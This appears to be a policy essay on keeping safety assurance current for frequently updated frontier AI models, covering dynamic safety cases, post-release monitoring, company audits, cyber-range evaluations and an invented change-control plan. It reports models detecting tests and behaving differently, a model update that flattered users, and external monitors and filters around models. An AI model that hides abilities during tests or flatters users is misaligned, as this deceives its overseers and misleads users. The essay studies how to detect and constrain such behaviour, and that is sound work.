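In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that most safety cases for frontier models mainly justify a single decision to deploy. The developer tests the finished model, finds no dangerous ability and concludes that it can release the model. By contrast, engineers make an aircraft engine safe through careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird strikes confirm only part of its safety. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case for a model to begin before training, for example with what to leave out of the training data, and to continue until the developer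 withdraws the model.

This would help with frequent updates, because many early decisions still apply to the next version. But the developer cannot tell from good training decisions what the new version will do, so it still needs the tests.

Some AI safety researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Greenblatt, for example, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence and that safety cases make people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues accept that a safety case can be written to confirm a decision already made, but reply that a proper one involves gathering evidence throughout development.

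A dynamic safety case also needs indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) points out that a claim is false if its indicator crosses the threshold, but can also be false when the indicator looks fine. The paper proposes extra monitors that flag any failure of the whole system that no lower-level indicator predicted. The GPT-4o update that flattered users would probably have triggered one of these monitors, since the automated results had looked good. Frontier developers could also adopt two requirements from UL 4600 now: recording which version each measurement came from, and considering whether to change the indicators when they update the software.

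It is less clear what monitoring after release should measure. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners lacked trusted standards and often did not know what to monitor. Developers' promises are also vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's statement that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", and asks for more detail on what would make an update necessary.

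### How frontier models differ from other products

A safety case holds only for a stated use and environment. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, note that engineers traditionally relied on people to stay within those limits, as when a pilot avoids extreme weather. A driverless car must enforce them itself. A general-purpose model has no comparable operational design domain, since the same model may help with a tax return, a rash and a computer virus within a minute.

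One response is to place the limits outside the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes systems in which monitors and filters around the model keep the whole system safe without the model being retrained. This resembles the safety envelope for cars, in which an ordinary program sets the limits. But a dangerous conversation is harder to define than an obstacle in the road, and the filters are often learned models too.

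System-level guardrails may also restrict a model less than they appear to. OpenAI tested how often related models responded to requests for advanced cybersecurity work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them, and the same model without its system-level guardrails responded to 2%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a related model for cyber defenders, responded to 95%. On this test, nearly all the restraint seems to have come from the model itself, which retraining changes.

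The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI developers, stresses a different problem, which is that nobody specifies most of a model's abilities. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) compares a general-purpose model with a classifier that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Test requirements for the classifier are fairly easy to write because its inputs and outputs are tightly limited and its risks are well understood. The Forum wants separate guidance for general-purpose models.

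Despite this difference, a regulator can name the few abilities that would be most dangerous and test for those, without listing everything a model can do. OpenAI, for example, defines a "critical" cyber model partly by whether it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help. Dangers that nobody thought of would remain, as they do for cars under SOTIF.

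Customers complicate matters further by modifying models or connecting them to other software. The developer may not know how customers use its model unless they monitor that use and report it, and Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. The Frontier Model Forum recommends different tests for models and for the systems built on them. It would then be reasonable for a developer to be responsible for its model and a bank for its chatbot, but the bank would need the old version to stay available while it tested each update. So would the maker of a medical device built on another company's model. If customers can download the weights, the developer cannot monitor every copy or withdraw a faulty one.

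The worst harms from frontier models would be extremely rare, so past experience is little help in estimating their likelihood. By the zero-failure bound, a month without a catastrophe shows only that the rate is below three a month. Developers can instead count more common events, such as attempts to get past the safeguards. UL 4600 similarly requires carmakers to use more than counts of past harm. But while carmakers can eventually check whether near misses predict crashes, nobody can check how well failed misuse attempts predict catastrophes, because that would require a record of catastrophes, which nobody should want.

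Feakins and colleagues see a related difficulty in the standard risk calculation, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the harm is human extinction, the severity seems infinite and even a negligible probability looks unacceptable. They suggest using the British principle of making risks "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company may stop adding protection once the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety. An auditor could check which protections a developer had rejected and why.

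Finally, researchers have found that some models can detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in use. Product regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and emit less during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on real roads. AI developers can likewise compare a model's answers in tests with its answers to similar requests from users. That would work for refusals, but it would not work well for a dangerous ability concealed in tests, because ordinary use might never reveal it either. Models' ability to detect tests is probably the most serious of the differences, since it weakens the test evidence that all four methods use.

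### Reassessing every version

Some important tests of frontier AI are cheap to repeat, whereas no carmaker could drive 275 million miles again after every update. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra to solve the hardest range, so a dozen attempts cost about $2,000.

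Governments have started to test models this way. On May 5, 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate models before release and after deployment (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). Developers may supply models with reduced safeguards, which lets testers see what the underlying model can do.

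Testers must also know exactly which version they are testing. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and in May it tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, with the same name. On one range, the model's successes rose from three in ten attempts to six, and the newer checkpoint also solved a second, previously unsolved range (Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The first result alone is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally able versions would produce a gap that large in the newer one's favour more than one time in ten. But the second result points the same way, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint. An April assessment of "Claude Mythos Preview" would not have described the model they were using.

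Speed is another problem. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13 but published the results on December 1, about two weeks after the launch. If OpenAI had replaced the model monthly, the public would have learned the results halfway through its use. Other tests are slower and more expensive than cyber ranges. The Frontier Model Forum wants biological tests to involve virologists and other specialists with laboratory experience, who could hardly repeat the tests every month.

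Feakins and colleagues' criticism also applies to this method, because it examines the finished version and says little about how the developer made it.

### Auditing the company

An audit of the developer's processes would cover that gap and would not have to be repeated for every version. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) borrows practices from aviation and nuclear power and recommends doing much of the risk management work before the final training run. According to the Frontier Model Forum, 12 major developers had published their own safety frameworks by April 2025, which would give an auditor a starting point.

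*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these company frameworks with international risk management standards. The frameworks deal with specific dangers of frontier AI, but they often don't explain why the company chose a threshold or what a test result implies about the likelihood and severity of harm. Without that reasoning, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its rules but cannot judge whether the rules make sense. The standards call for such reasoning, but they are abstract and their committees revise them slowly. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the frameworks with the standards.

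Standards bodies have begun work on the problem:

- In the United States, a committee called INCITS is developing a framework for managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's director expects it to keep pace with the technology (ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)).
- At ISO and IEC, Singapore has proposed a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which the responsible committee considered in April 2026. It covers benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave (IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026)). Its editor is also working on a preliminary project on the safety of AI models, systems and applications (Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026)).
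- NIST has drafted voluntary practices for benchmark tests of language models. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the usual time from proposal to publication at 18 to 36 months. Counted from the INCITS announcement in June 2026, that range would put publication between December 2027 and June 2029. Manheim, a researcher quoted by Rao and colleagues, thinks standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient even in a year.

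This is a strong objection to a standard that names particular tests, but a weaker one to a standard for processes. A requirement to replace a test before models outgrow it would still make sense in 2029. The main argument against relying on audits alone, which also applied to the Dutch proposal for cars, is that perhaps nobody outside the company would examine the model itself.

### Tests that models outgrow

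Advance authorisation depends on tests more than the other methods do, because the regulator approves the test and may never see the version that passes it. No one seems to have publicly proposed a predetermined change control plan for a frontier model. The Forum's point about unspecified abilities and AISI's cyber ranges are both good reasons for caution.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. The simulation has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI expected that simulated networks without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models.

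AISI spent five months designing and building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra solved the range in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The models had their cyber safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders and had some extra access because of a setup error, so the results do not show what the public versions would do against a well-defended company.

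Zero Energy can still show that a new model is dangerous, but if two models always succeed, their success rates can no longer show which is more capable. They differ only in time and cost, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A change plan that required a model to fail Zero Energy would have worked for updates to GPT-5.6 Sol, but every update to Astra would probably violate it. Requiring each version to do no better than the last would be useless once the last version had a perfect score.

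A model's failure on a test can become outdated even if neither the model nor the test changes. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached its computation limit, so a model that fails today might succeed with more computation.

Other tests have aged just as quickly. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Slater, a security entrepreneur, said his company's AI agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Tests with several levels of difficulty may last longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges in one suite and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top tier, so the suite could still measure improvement.

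### A change plan for a monthly update

In an invented example, a developer makes monthly updates to a model it runs on its own servers. The model is weaker than the latest frontier models and cannot finish a 32-step cyber range. In December, an outside testing body assesses the current version and approves a plan for the next six updates. The plan would have to be voluntary for now.

Under the plan, a developer could train the same underlying model further on listed kinds of data, correct known errors and make filters stricter. A new underlying model, new tools, weaker safeguards or a new kind of training signal would need a full assessment. The GPT-4o update would have needed one because it added a new training signal from users' ratings.

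The outside body runs two tests and keeps their contents secret. In the first, the model makes 30 attempts at the cyber range with its safeguards off. It must not finish any of them and must complete no more than 14 steps on average. In the second, it receives 2,000 harmful requests with its safeguards on. It may give at most 20 harmful answers, and at most five to requests that the last released version refused.

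| Version | Average steps on the range | Harmful answers | Newly harmful answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 10 | 12 | – | Fully assessed |
| January | 11 | 10 | 3 | Released |
| February | 11 | 9 | 8 | Rejected |
| March | 15 | 8 | 2 | Plan suspended |

None of these versions finishes the range. A version that could finish one attempt in ten would have a 4% chance of failing all 30 attempts. But the average number of steps completed can give an earlier warning. In AISI's April tests, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones without finishing, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished three times.

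February's version gives nine harmful answers, fewer than January's, but eight of them are new. The developer can correct the version and try again up to three times a month.

The March version gives the fewest harmful answers of any version but triggers the stop rule, because its hacking ability has grown beyond what the outside body assessed. The developer must keep offering the January version and can use the March version only for testing, even inside the company, until a full assessment is complete. Ziosi and colleagues likewise recommend deciding in advance what action will follow each result. The stop rule also applies if anyone discovers a dangerous ability not listed in the plan, or if the model refuses harmful requests much more often in tests than in real use.

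New versions go to 1% of users for the first two days. If the filters catch twice as many harmful answers per million conversations as before, the developer withdraws the update.

The tests expire on June 30. After that, passing them no longer authorises a release, and each update needs a full assessment until the outside body has approved new tests. They expire sooner if their contents leak, or if a larger computing budget lets December's version finish the range. A fixed date is safer than a promise to replace the tests when necessary, because a developer with an update due has an incentive to consider the old ones good enough.

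In June, the outside body runs the old and new tests on the same version so it can set new thresholds comparable to the old ones. If the new range takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, work has to begin on January 1, the day the plan takes effect.
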